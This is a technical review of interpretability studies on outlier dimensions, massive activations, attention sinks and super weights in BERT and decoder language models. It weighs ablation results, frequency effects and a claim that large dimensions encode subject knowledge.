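Unlike the transformers described so far, Google's BERT is an encoder. It processes a whole passage at once, including the words after a gap, and is trained to fill in hidden tokens. GPT-2 and nearly all current chat models are decoders, which use only the preceding text to predict the next token. BERT also applies LayerNorm after each block adds its output, so the next layer receives the normalised vector as its residual stream. This LayerNorm has a learned gain and bias for each dimension, and setting both to zero forces that dimension to zero at every token position.

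Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, used this to switch off dimensions in six BERT-family models. They called a dimension an outlier if its gain and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the layer's average in at least half of the layers. They loosened this rule for two models that it didn't fit well. Two or three dimensions per model qualified. In BERT-base, which has 768 dimensions, the outliers were dimensions 308 and 381.

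They then disabled each dimension in turn, in all layers at once, and measured the cross-entropy loss on hidden tokens from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so lower is better.

| Model | Full model | One non-outlier off (average) | Most damaging outlier off | All outliers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
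| BERT-large | 2.28 | 2.29 | 3.22 | 5.49 |
| BERT-base | 2.30 | 2.31 | 3.33 | 4.53 |
| Multilingual BERT | 1.93 | 1.95 | 3.21 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa | 1.99 | 2.03 | 5.23 | 7.85 |
| BERT-medium | 2.00 | 2.01 | 2.87 | 3.21 |
| BERT-small | 2.26 | 2.26 | 2.44 | 2.93 |

RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with a different training recipe, degraded most. If the loss uses natural logarithms, zeroing a single dimension cut the typical probability of the right token from about 14% to 0.5%. *BERT Busters* describes the corresponding rise in loss as almost a factor of 4 in its text, but its table shows a factor of 2.6 with one outlier off and 3.9 with both off. With both off, RoBERTa also replaced words that weren't masked with nonsense.

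This is strong evidence that these models depend on particular dimensions. The comparison covers every other dimension, so the result can't be due to a lucky choice of controls, but the controls aren't matched for size. Kovaleva and colleagues partly addressed this by disabling the 12 largest biases in BERT-base, wherever they were, together with their gains. The loss rose to 3.21, nearly as high as the 3.32 for dimension 308 and well above the 2.44 for dimension 381. However, their statistics show that in eight of the twelve layers the largest bias belongs to 308 or 381. This control therefore probably switched off many of the same parameters, which makes it weak evidence that size alone explains most of the damage.

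In BERT-base, the damage also grew as the edit covered more layers. Disabling the two outliers in only the first or only the last layer had little effect. The result therefore comes from holding a dimension at zero through most of the model, a much broader intervention than changing one entry at layer 12.

The two outliers seemed at first to affect different practical tasks. Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on the tasks in GLUE, a standard set of language tests, and then disabled each dimension. Disabling 308 lowered the score for rating how similar two sentences are by 23.4 points, but the score for judging whether a sentence is grammatical by only 2.2. Disabling 381 lowered them by 4.4 and 22.2 points, respectively. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with five fine-tuning runs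 per task. The ranking held, but disabling 308 now lowered the grammaticality score by 9.6 points, and the similarity scores without it had a standard deviation of 17 points across runs, so a single fine-tuned model would have been a poor guide to the size of either effect.

Fine-tuning can also repair the loss. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both outliers, dimensions 308 and 381, before fine-tuning instead of afterwards, BERT-base ended up only 0.7 to 2.9 points below the intact model. Disabling these dimensions breaks a network that has learned to use them, but with further training it can learn to do the tasks without them.

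The evidence that any single dimension matters is weak in GPT-2, the model in the study most similar to current ones. GPT-2 normalises before each block, so Kovaleva and colleagues had to zero the MLP weights that write to the dimension instead. Doing this for the most damaging dimension raised the loss from 3.0 to 3.2, while doing it for six dimensions together multiplied the perplexity by more than 300. The researchers attribute the small effect of a single dimension to GPT-2's larger size, but the edit was also milder, because attention blocks could still write to the dimension.

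### Large values with small effects

Someone looking for a dimension to edit will naturally start with the largest entries. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that size is a poor guide to influence. They started from cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two vectors are, which divides the dot product by both vectors' lengths. Because a dot product is a sum over dimensions, one can calculate how much each dimension contributes:

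$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

They averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, using 768-dimensional versions of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Three dimensions accounted for 97% of the average similarity in the last layer of GPT-2, and a single dimension accounted for 99.6% in one layer of XLNet. In XLNet's last layer, dimension 667 averages 180, while the other entries scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. That makes dimension 667 about eight times as large as the length of the vector formed by the other 767 entries.

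Timkey and van Schijndel then set each dimension in the last four layers of each model to zero, one dimension in one layer at a time. They measured the KL divergence between the original and edited predictions, averaged over 10,000 predictions. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity changed the predictions very little. In BERT, the mismatch between their dominance and their effect on predictions was milder. These "rogue" dimensions often mattered more than ordinary ones, but far less than their size would suggest.

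An entry of 180 can be nearly irrelevant, possibly because of how the final step of the computation uses it, although Timkey and van Schijndel did not test this explanation. The entry adds 180 times a weight to each token's logit. If that weight is almost the same for every token, all the logits shift by about the same amount and the probabilities barely change. The method of removal also matters, because they zeroed the entry's gain and bias, which LayerNorm applies after dividing by the standard deviation, so the other entries did not get larger.

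The result agrees with *BERT Busters*, where switching off the outliers in the last layer alone also did little. A dimension that is essential to the intermediate layers can have almost no effect at the output.

*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports less extreme figures for the models it covers. The dimension with the most variance holds about 9% of the total on average, and between 1% and 17% in individual models. Newer models may still have outliers as extreme as those in older models, because variance does not reflect a dimension's average value. An entry that was always 180 would add nothing to the variance but would almost entirely determine cosine similarity.

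A single outlier dimension can nevertheless carry usable information, at least after fine-tuning. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) fine-tuned small models on GLUE tasks, then searched for the linear rule that best separated the answers using only the value of the highest-variance outlier dimension. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, GPT-2, ALBERT and two Pythia models lost between 0% and 3.4% of their performance under this rule, while BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and the smallest Pythia model lost between 21% and 34%. The experiment reads the dimension without changing it, so it doesn't show that the intact model uses the value in this way. Fine-tuning for a two-way choice may also make a dimension encode the answer when it didn't before.

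### The link to word frequency

Puccetti and colleagues asked what the outliers in BERT and RoBERTa respond to. They used a stricter definition, counting only dimensions that meet the size criterion and also do at least five times as much damage when removed. Because the damage is part of this definition, it isn't a finding, but they could still ask what these dimensions have in common.

They propose token frequency as the explanation. In BERT-base, the values in dimensions 308 and 381 correlate with how often the token at that position occurs in the training data, much more than values in random dimensions do. For 381, the correlation peaks in the middle layers, where removing the dimension also does the most harm. For 308, the correlation is strong in the early layers and fades later, but removing the dimension hurts the prediction of hidden tokens more towards the end of the network. Frequency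 therefore explains 381 better than 308. Even within one model, the same dimension behaves differently from layer to layer.

Some of the damage may come through attention. In many of BERT's attention heads, most positions attend to the same few tokens, such as punctuation marks and the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. In an example from Puccetti and colleagues, this pattern disappears when both outliers are switched off. Across 1,500 passages, the tokens with large values in these dimensions also tended to receive the most attention. If the outliers help to direct attention, removing them would disturb almost any prediction.

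To test whether frequency causes the outliers, Puccetti and colleagues trained three BERT-medium models from the same starting weights:

- With ordinary text and a separator token after every sentence, removing the worst outlier cost 12.7 points on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.
- With a separator only after every 256 tokens, which made it about a tenth as common, the cost was 31.8 points.
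- With many common tokens replaced by random rare ones, the cost was 2.4 points.

Scrambling the common words nearly removed the effect, which fits the frequency account. It also lowered the full model's accuracy by almost 3 points, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that a worse model may have less accuracy to lose. The 31.8 points do not fit easily with their claim that the very frequent separator token contributes to the outliers. They suggest that this model relies more heavily on its outlier because it has only one. Each condition had only one training run, so the difference could also be due to chance.

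They also found that, across 200,000 sentences, BERT filled the gaps with common tokens more often and rare tokens less often when its outliers were switched off. RoBERTa behaved similarly, but the most thorough study of newer models found the reverse.

### Eight decoder models

In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied eight decoders with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They took 50,000 non-overlapping fragments of WikiText, gave each model the first 100 words, and counted a prediction as correct if the most probable token matched the start of word 101.

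They ranked the absolute values of every dimension in the last layer across all these contexts and called the top 1% extreme. A dimension is an outlier if its median value is extreme, so it has to be extreme in at least half of the contexts. This excludes massive activations, which appear only at particular tokens. The rule also limits the number of outliers. Each outlier accounts for at least 25,000 extreme values, and a model with 5,120 dimensions has 2.56 million extreme values in total, so at most 102 dimensions could qualify. The models had between 4 and 38 outliers.

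| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model (%) | Accuracy, outliers set to zero (%) | Accuracy, only outliers kept (%) | Different tokens predicted, full model | Different tokens predicted, outliers set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 4.7 | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 1.7 | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 1.2 | 8,034 | 12,030 |
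| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1 | 41.0 | 7.4 | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 | 1.3 | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 0.0 | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 0.1 | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM-12B | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 0.0 | 8,029 | 1,821 |

In Qwen-14B, setting 38 outlier dimensions out of 5,120 to zero removed more than a third of the model's correct predictions. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen dimensions, repeated with ten random draws, never changed any model's accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

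The random dimensions are again much smaller than the outliers, whose values lie on average at least eight standard deviations above the mean, so the drop in accuracy alone doesn't show that the outliers do anything in particular. In a more convincing reverse experiment, Macocco and colleagues zeroed every last-layer dimension except the outliers, and compared this with keeping an equal number of random dimensions. The overall size of the remaining values doesn't affect accuracy here, because scaling them all by the same positive factor doesn't change the order of the logits. Keeping random dimensions gave less than 0.1% accuracy in every model, while keeping the outliers gave between 1.2% and 7.4% in the first five models in the table.

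A very crude rule would score about as well, since "the" or "a" is the right answer in 7.5% of the contexts. With only their outliers left, Pythia-12B predicted "the" 15,272 times out of 50,000 and "a" 5,015 times, and OLMo-2-13B predicted "the" 21,532 times. Llama-3-8B most often predicted "in", the comma and the opening bracket.

Removing only the outliers had the opposite effect, and every model except StableLM-12B predicted a wider range of tokens. Macocco and colleagues also plotted how often Pythia-12B predicts each token against how often the token occurs in WikiText, on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 would mean that predictions rise in proportion to frequency. The full model has a slope of 1.35, so it overuses common tokens, and without the outliers the slope falls to 0.74. The slope also falls in every other model except StableLM-12B, though only slightly in OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B.

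### How a few dimensions favour common words

The edited vector is evidently the one after the final normalisation, because Macocco and colleagues multiply it directly by the unembedding matrix and list the normalisation's parameters among the possible sources of the large values. Only one matrix multiplication follows the edit, so no later block can compensate for it, and removing an outlier doesn't make the other entries grow. The experiment therefore avoids two of the main difficulties in interpreting edits deeper in a model.

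It also lets them split each logit exactly. If c is the final vector, u_t the row of the unembedding matrix for token t, and O the set of outlier dimensions, then

$$\text{logit}_t=\sum_{i\in O}c_i\,u_{t,i}+\sum_{i\notin O}c_i\,u_{t,i}$$

When Pythia-12B predicts a common word such as "the", its 36 outlier dimensions contribute about as much to that word's logit as the other 5,084 dimensions. Common tokens tend to have large weights on these outlier dimensions.

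The outliers add a nearly constant amount to the scores of common words such as "the". The model can still predict other words when the remaining dimensions raise their scores by enough to outweigh this. Macocco and colleagues examined contexts in which Pythia-12B predicts "States", and found that the outliers still contribute around 5 to the score of "the", about the same as when the model predicts "the". The same held for other words and models, apart from Gemma-2-9B and OPT-13B, where the outliers' contributions sum to almost nothing.

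Part of this finding is unsurprising because Macocco and colleagues chose test words that the model predicts equally often with and without its outliers. The other dimensions therefore had to be able to produce those words. The more informative part is that the bonus for "the" stayed just as large, which the choice of words did not guarantee.

A bonus of this kind could mislead someone testing factual prompts. Suppose a model continues "Rome is in" with "the" (as in "the heart of Italy"), with "Italy" second, 2 logits behind, and the outliers contribute 5 logits to "the" and 1 to "Italy". Setting the outliers to zero puts "Italy" 2 logits ahead, so the model now answers "Italy". The experimenter might conclude that these dimensions had been suppressing knowledge of geography, when the edit had only removed a general preference for "the". The same edit would also promote rare words on prompts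 where they are wrong, which is presumably why accuracy over the 50,000 contexts goes down.

Saved copies of Pythia-12B from different points in training show that its preference for common words came before the outliers. After 500 steps the model had one outlier dimension, and removing it changed nothing, but the model already predicted only 667 different tokens and overused "the", "and" and "of". By step 4,000 it had 38 outliers, but removing them lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. The drop grew to 3.3 points at step 16,000 and 8.7 at the end of training. Macocco and colleagues conclude that the model first learned the preference by other means and later moved it into these dimensions, so that the others could respond to context.

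The outlier dimensions also changed during training, and only 11 of the 38 at step 4,000 were still outliers at the end. A dimension's index therefore does not reliably indicate its role, even between two stages of the same training run.

### From a set of dimensions to a single one

Macocco and colleagues go further than most studies of individual coordinates. They found a function that can be stated in one sentence, tested it on tens of thousands of inputs, and traced it through the arithmetic to the output. It is reasonable to conclude that some coordinates of the final vector serve a function in several of these models, which the rotation argument alone gives no reason to expect.

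This conclusion applies to each model's outliers as a set, because the study reports the effect of removing them together. Dividing that effect by the number of outliers doesn't give the effect of each one. In BERT-base, removing dimension 308 alone raises the loss by 1.02 and removing 381 alone raises it by 0.14, but removing both raises it by 2.23, almost twice the sum. In a set of 38 dimensions, one might account for most of the effect, or removing any single one might make little difference while the others remain. The individual dimensions also differ in direction. In Pythia-12B, some outliers are larger when the model predicts common tokens, and others are larger when it predicts rare ones.

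Macocco and colleagues note that many other dimensions have values that correlate strongly with token frequency, but they leave the effect of removing those to future work. Until someone tests that, it is safer to say that the outliers implement this preference than to say that only the outliers do.

Three models deviate from the pattern in different ways. OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B have outliers that meet the definition but could be removed with almost no loss of accuracy. With only its four outliers left, OPT-13B predicted the token "I" in 46,181 of the 50,000 contexts, although this is weak evidence about normal operation, where their contributions nearly cancel. StableLM-12B clearly depends on its outliers, since it lost 19.2 points without them, more than any other model. Judged by accuracy alone, it would seem the best example of the pattern. But removing the outliers also made it predict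 far fewer different tokens, rather than more, and the outliers alone favoured no particular word.

The smallest of the eight models has 7 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for a model with a few hundred million. The edits also act only on the last layer, and most of the outliers there are not outliers in earlier layers, so the results don't predict the effect of changing the same dimension halfway through the model.

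### Why BERT went the other way

BERT predicts common words more often when its outlier dimensions are switched off, while most of the decoders predict them less often. Macocco and colleagues suggest two reasons for the conflict. BERT is an encoder while their models are decoders, and the two studies chose their outliers by different criteria. The criteria do differ a good deal, as Puccetti and colleagues looked for unusual normalisation parameters that recur in the same dimension through many layers, whereas most of the dimensions that Macocco and colleagues removed stand out only at the end of the network.

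The difference between encoders and decoders is less convincing by itself. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, studied the prediction head, the last part of a model, which turns the final vector into word probabilities. They removed the bias of its LayerNorm, a fixed vector that the model adds in every context. Both BERT, an encoder, and GPT-2, a decoder, then predicted rare words more and common words less, the same direction of change as in the newer decoders.

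The location of the edit may matter more. BERT's prediction head has an extra layer and its own LayerNorm, and Puccetti and colleagues zeroed parameters only in the 12 layers before the head. Their edit would have damaged BERT's representation of the context but left the head's bias towards common words intact. A model with less information about the context but the same bias should predict common words more often, as BERT did. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that BERT-base's vectors are almost perpendicular to the frequency bias before the head adds it, so the edit would have had little of that bias to remove. Macocco and colleagues edited the final vector, which already contains the decoders' preference for common words.

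This explanation fits the published results but is untested. One could test it by swapping the procedures, holding a decoder's outliers at zero through all its layers and editing BERT only at the last vector inside its prediction head. If the location of the edit causes the difference, the decoder should then favour common words and BERT should favour rare ones.

Kobayashi and colleagues also found that the same edit can have very different effects within one family of models, which is a reason to repeat such tests at several sizes. The bias they edited is a whole vector, not a single dimension. They used KL divergence to compare each model's average predictions with the word frequencies in its training data. Removing the bias raised the divergence from 0.14 to 0.83 in GPT-2 small, but only from 0.14 to 0.17 in GPT-2 XL. It also raised perplexity on human-written text from 19.4 to 65.9 in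 the small model and from 11.4 to 12.1 in GPT-2 XL. Scaling the bias to 0.7 of its normal strength in GPT-2 XL made the generated text more varied with almost no increase in perplexity, while scaling it to 0.6 in GPT-2 small raised perplexity to 24.1.

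## Massive activations: damage when removed, and a claim that they can steer topics

Massive activations, unlike outlier dimensions, appear at only a few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, count a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median size of the activations around it. In LLaMA2-7B, a Meta model with 4,096 residual dimensions, they found at most four such values among the roughly 40,000 activations that a short text produces at one layer. They were always in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest was about 2,600, while the median activation size was 0.2. In LLaMA2-13B, massive activations appeared only at the first token, while in Mixtral-8x7B they also appeared at words such as "and" and "of".

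Massive activations appear abruptly. In LLaMA2-7B, they emerge at layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30, and shrink in the last layers. Sun and colleagues looked for outlier dimensions in the two LLaMA2 models and found 10 and 25 respectively, none of which held a massive activation.

### How an early MLP produces them

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the jump to a single MLP block near the start of each of six models. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this is the second layer's MLP. They fed the model random five-token sequences and looked at the normalised residual vector this MLP reads. In one example, entry 894 was 8.8 at the first token, and every other entry there was smaller than 2. At the other four tokens, entry 894 was between −0.8 and 1.0. The MLP's output had massive activations only at the first token.

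The size of the jump comes from the way neurons work in newer models. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one of them through a function called SiLU, and multiplies the results. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. If x is the value of entry 894, the neuron's value is

$$\text{SiLU}(p\,x + r)\,(q\,x + s)$$

where p and q are the neuron's weights on that entry, and r and s collect the contributions of all other entries. When px is large and positive, this is close to pqx², so doubling x roughly quadruples the output. When px is large and negative, the neuron switches off. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, neuron 1417 dominates the response to a large value in entry 894, and its output vector has nearly all its length in a few residual dimensions. Those few dimensions become massive. In the other five models two or three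 neurons with similar output vectors share the work.

To test whether entry 894 alone is enough to produce massive activations, Mao and colleagues took vectors of random numbers, swapped the largest number into a chosen entry, and fed them to the MLP. Massive activations appeared when that entry was 894, but not when it was 0 or 1742. The control is unusually well matched because the vectors all contain the same numbers in a different order.

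Mao and colleagues overwrote entry 894 at the first token of ten ordinary sentences, changing only the input to this one MLP. They then measured how much attention the first token received from the other positions in the next layer. The average was 89% in the unedited model. It stayed near 89% for every value down to −2.5, and fell to about 46% at −7.5 and below. Setting the entry to zero therefore did almost nothing, and zero ablation alone would have suggested that the entry had no effect. Yet other tokens have values near zero there and no massive activations. A large value in entry 894 can start the process, but evidently isn't necessary at the first token. The rest of that token's vector may keep neuron 1417 on through r and s, though Mao and colleagues did not test this.

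The critical entry is a different dimension in each model (310 in LLaMA-2-7B, 1395 in Qwen2.5-1.5B), and in three of the six models it has to be strongly negative instead of positive. In LLaMA-2-7B, it is not one of the two dimensions where the massive values end up.

### The link to attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that draws a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. Sun and colleagues found that sinks form at the same tokens as massive activations, in the layers after those activations appear. Normalisation helps to explain why. At a token where dimensions 1415 and 2533 hold 2,557 and −1,507, these two entries alone give an RMS of about 46. Dividing by the RMS reduces them to about 55 and −32, and an ordinary entry of 0.2 to 0.004. The attention block therefore receives practically the same vector on every prompt, dominated by these two entries, whichever word is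 at that position.

Each later position then receives nearly the same contribution from the sink. Sun and colleagues call this an implicit bias, meaning a constant that the model adds regardless of the input. To test the idea, they trained a small GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in every attention head, so each head could attend to a constant instead of a real token. This model performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2 and developed no massive activations. The result agrees with Kaul and colleagues' finding that extreme values at the first token depend largely on how attention works.

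### Zero against the mean

In 2024, Sun and colleagues also tested whether trained models depend on massive activations by editing them once, in the layer where they first appear. Setting four of these values to zero in LLaMA2-7B made perplexity on Wikipedia text too large to represent and lowered average accuracy on five question sets from 69% to 37%. Setting the same values to their average over 100 texts left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 69%.

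Zeroing an equal number of median-sized activations did no harm, but that is a far smaller edit than zeroing the massive ones. The result of setting the massive activations to their mean is more informative, because it shows that the model depends on a large value in these places but that the exact value on a given prompt hardly matters.

Zeroing the two huge entries at a token also makes that token's other entries larger after normalisation. If the remaining entries had an RMS of 1, each would become about 46 times larger, so later layers would receive substantial values from entries that normalisation usually shrinks to almost zero.

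Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the experiment on many more models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025). The table gives some of the perplexities they measured on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Unedited | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 9.07 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
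| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Zeroing massive activations ruins some models and barely affects others, even within the Gemma-2 family. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models it will ruin.

Their last column is weaker evidence than it looks. These runs put a special marker at the start of every text, as is standard for most models. A decoder computes the first position from the first token alone, so the activations at the marker are identical on every prompt. Replacing them with their means changes nothing, so the edit tests only the massive activations at later tokens. Sun and colleagues left the marker out by default, so their first token varied from text to text and replacing its activations with their means did change them.

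### When one weight is enough

Yu and colleagues (2025) reported that deleting a single weight can multiply a model's perplexity by orders of magnitude, and they traced the extreme activations back to these "super weights". Each super weight is in the matrix through which an MLP writes to the residual stream, and it connects one neuron to one residual dimension.

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the weights at the published positions in five models, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-1B, perplexity rose 3,663-fold, and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a science test with four options per question, fell from 61% to 27%, close to guessing. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024, but accuracy fell only from 73% to 61%, so a multiple-choice score can miss most of the damage. In five other models, zeroing weights chosen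 only for their size had no measurable effect, so a large weight isn't necessarily critical.

They then tested whether super weights are a good place to change a model. Training only the largest weights in OLMo-1B, whether 100 or as many as 8,192, reduced ARC-Easy accuracy to about 25%. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised it to 64%. Most of the large weights they trained weren't super weights, so this isn't a pure test, but it suggests that the parts a model depends on most can be poor places to adjust it.

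### A protected channel

Sun and colleagues' small GPT-2 shows that a model can learn to do without massive activations. Researchers disagree about whether these activations serve a purpose in ordinary transformers or are a side effect of the design. One suspected cause is that the model's residual stream has to hold both its intermediate work and its final answer.

In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) separated these two jobs by training models of 160 and 290 million parameters with two streams. Layers can write to and erase from a scratch stream D, but they can only add to a protected stream C. By the end of training, the model computes its logits from C alone. If massive activations came from the conflict between the two jobs, C should have stayed free of them.

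The comparison included a standard model and one with QK-normalisation, a change to attention known to shrink outliers. In the table, the size ratio compares the strongest dimension's average size with the median dimension's. The start-token ratio compares the strongest dimension's size at the first token with its average over all tokens.

| 290M model, stream that feeds the logits | Size ratio | Start-token ratio | Share of layers in which the same dimension is strongest |
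|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.3 | 1.01 | 92% |
| Standard with QK-normalisation | 6.8 | 0.13 | 50% |
| Protected stream | 7.0 | 3.36 | 58% |
| Protected stream, stronger penalty on adding to it | 6.3 | 4.69 | 96% |

The outlier reappeared in the protected stream. It was smaller than in the standard model but more concentrated on the first token, and discouraging writes to C increased that concentration. The 160M model gave a similar result. Vemula takes this as evidence that the model needs the outlier for something.

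The design allows a simpler explanation. Each layer updates the protected stream by

$$C_\ell = C_{\ell-1} + c_\ell\,P(D_\ell)$$

where c is a gate between 0 and 1, and P is a learned map that starts training as an exact copy. An outlier in the scratch stream will therefore pass into C unless training removes it, and dimension 22 was in fact the strongest in both streams. Vemula didn't delete it from C to see whether the model depended on it. The model with QK-normalisation had almost no first-token concentration and reached about the same perplexity as the others. The standard model's own outlier was no larger at the first token than elsewhere, which makes it closer to an outlier dimension than to the massive activations in LLaMA2. With one training run per design, the experiment shows that a separate answer channel doesn't prevent outliers, but it is weak evidence that models need them.

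### Needed is not the same as informative

A model can depend on an activation value that contains no information about the prompt. The clearest case is the value at a start marker, which is the same for every prompt and so can't indicate whether a prompt is about biology or geography.

Zero ablation can't separate these two properties because it removes both the constant and varying parts of a value. Mean replacement removes only the variation, and patching can then test whether that variation encodes the subject.

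A dimension might also hold a huge constant at the first token and smaller values elsewhere that vary with the topic. The strongest published claim that large dimensions are interpretable is based on this possibility.

### The case for domain-critical dimensions

Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, argue that large dimensions are specialised units that encode particular subjects. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B-it, Google's instruction-trained model with 2,304 residual dimensions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For each subject, they used 50 questions to find its dimensions and another 50 to evaluate them.

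They first set one dimension at a time to zero in every layer. Zeroing the most damaging dimension lowered average accuracy across subjects by 14.6 points, from 56.5% to 41.9%. Only about 12 dimensions lowered it by 4 points or more. In Qwen-3-8B, the most damaging dimension lowered accuracy by 51 points.

Searching this way is slow, so they proposed a shortcut based on size. The score of dimension j is

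$$s_j=\operatorname{mean}_{l,n}\,\Bigl|\operatorname{mean}_{t}\,h_j(l,n,t)\Bigr|$$

where h is the dimension's value at layer l and token t of question n. One averages the value over the tokens of a question, drops the sign, and averages over questions and layers. The 100 dimensions with the highest scores are the subject's "domain-critical dimensions". They include on average 89% of the ten most damaging dimensions from the slow search, so size does predict damage in this model.

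The evidence that these dimensions carry meaning comes from heatmaps, which colour each token of a question by the dimension's value at that token. In biology questions, dimension 2106 is highest at words such as "ATP", "respiration" and "phosphorylation", and in a question about lipids at "acids", "fatty" and "glycerol". Roh and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini sort the 100 tokens with the highest values into categories. For dimension 2106, it classed 73% as biology terms in the biology questions, but mostly general words in the mathematics questions. For dimension 334, which ranks first in both subjects, it classed 84% as biology terms in biology and 53% as mathematics terms in mathematics. Roh and colleagues describe dimension 334 as a marker of the domain and topic. They found comparable dimensions in Gemma-2-9B-it and Llama-3.1-8B.

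Some of this evidence is convincing. Dimension 2106 also varies much more within biology questions than within mathematics questions (a variance of 80 against 34), as one would expect if it responded to biological vocabulary. But biology questions are full of biology terms, and GPT-4o-mini was instructed to prefer the subject categories whenever a token was relevant. Without the same count for randomly chosen dimensions, it's hard to say how unusual 73% or 84% is.

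The published values also provide weaker support for dimension 334. Its value is 147.3 at the word "biology" and 146.6 at "mathematics", so it barely distinguishes the two. It is 123.7 at "hydrophobic" in the lipids question and 120.8 at an ordinary "the". It is 2,043.9 at the start marker in all four example questions, as it must be, since nothing before the marker differs.

That constant also affects the selection rule, which averages over all tokens, including the marker. Dimension 535 has a value of 932 at the marker and at most about 15 elsewhere in the examples. In a 200-token question, the marker alone would add 4.7 to the dimension's average, which is more than the score of the 50th-ranked dimension in biology (2.95). The rule therefore favours dimensions with massive activations, whatever the subject. Eight of the ten highest-ranked dimensions for biology are also in the top ten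 for mathematics.

Dimension 1046 is supposed to detect numbers and symbols, but its highest value in a question about a triangle is 0.4, and most of its ten highest values are negative. Because the rule selects this dimension for the size of its activations, its large values must be negative ones at other tokens. It may still respond to numbers by moving up towards zero, but that isn't strong activation in the usual sense.

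Zeroing dimension 334 everywhere also removes its massive activation at the start marker, which probably explains the damage without involving subject knowledge. Owen and colleagues found that removing massive activations raised perplexity more than twelvefold in the closely related Gemma-2-2B. Roh and colleagues did not separate the two effects, which one could do by leaving the marker's value alone and replacing the dimension with its mean at all other tokens.

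The study includes one useful control, which zeroed a dimension with the same rank from a randomly chosen other subject. At rank 5, zeroing the subject's own dimension lowered the score by 3.4 points, while zeroing the other subject's lowered it by 1.9. At rank 10, the drops were 3.4 and 1.8 points. This is the study's best evidence that the effects depend on the subject, although each gap is less than one question out of 50.

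### Steering only the selected dimensions

The second half of the study tries to improve the model's answers. For each subject, Roh and colleagues split the 50 identification questions into those the model answered correctly and those it got wrong. At each layer they subtracted the average activation of the wrong group from that of the right group, which gives a steering vector v. They then changed the residual vector h to

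$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\,(m \odot v)$$

where α is the strength and m is a list of ones and zeros that keeps only the selected dimensions (⊙ multiplies entry by entry). For whole-dimension steering, the comparison method, m is all ones. When a model is strong, v rests on little data. If it answers 94% of the questions correctly, the wrong group contains about three.

| Model | Accuracy without steering (%) | All dimensions steered (points) | Selected dimensions steered (points) |
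|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 56.5 | +1.5 | +3.1 |
| OLMo-2-1B-Instruct | 38.8 | +2.7 | +4.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.6 | +1.6 | +3.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 73.3 | +1.5 | +2.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 70.6 | −0.1 | +1.4 |

In Gemma-2-2B-it, steering the selected dimensions beat steering all dimensions in 34 subjects, lost in 5 and tied in 18. It also did better overall in the other four models. The outcome is accuracy on a subject's questions, not whether the model turns to that subject, so "steering topics" would be too strong a description.

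These gains appear to have been measured on the same questions used to choose the settings, so they are not held-out results. For each subject, Roh and colleagues tried ten strengths from 0.1 to 1.0 and, for the selected dimensions, five set sizes from 100 to 500, then reported the best accuracy. They describe only identification and evaluation questions, with no separate questions for choosing the settings.

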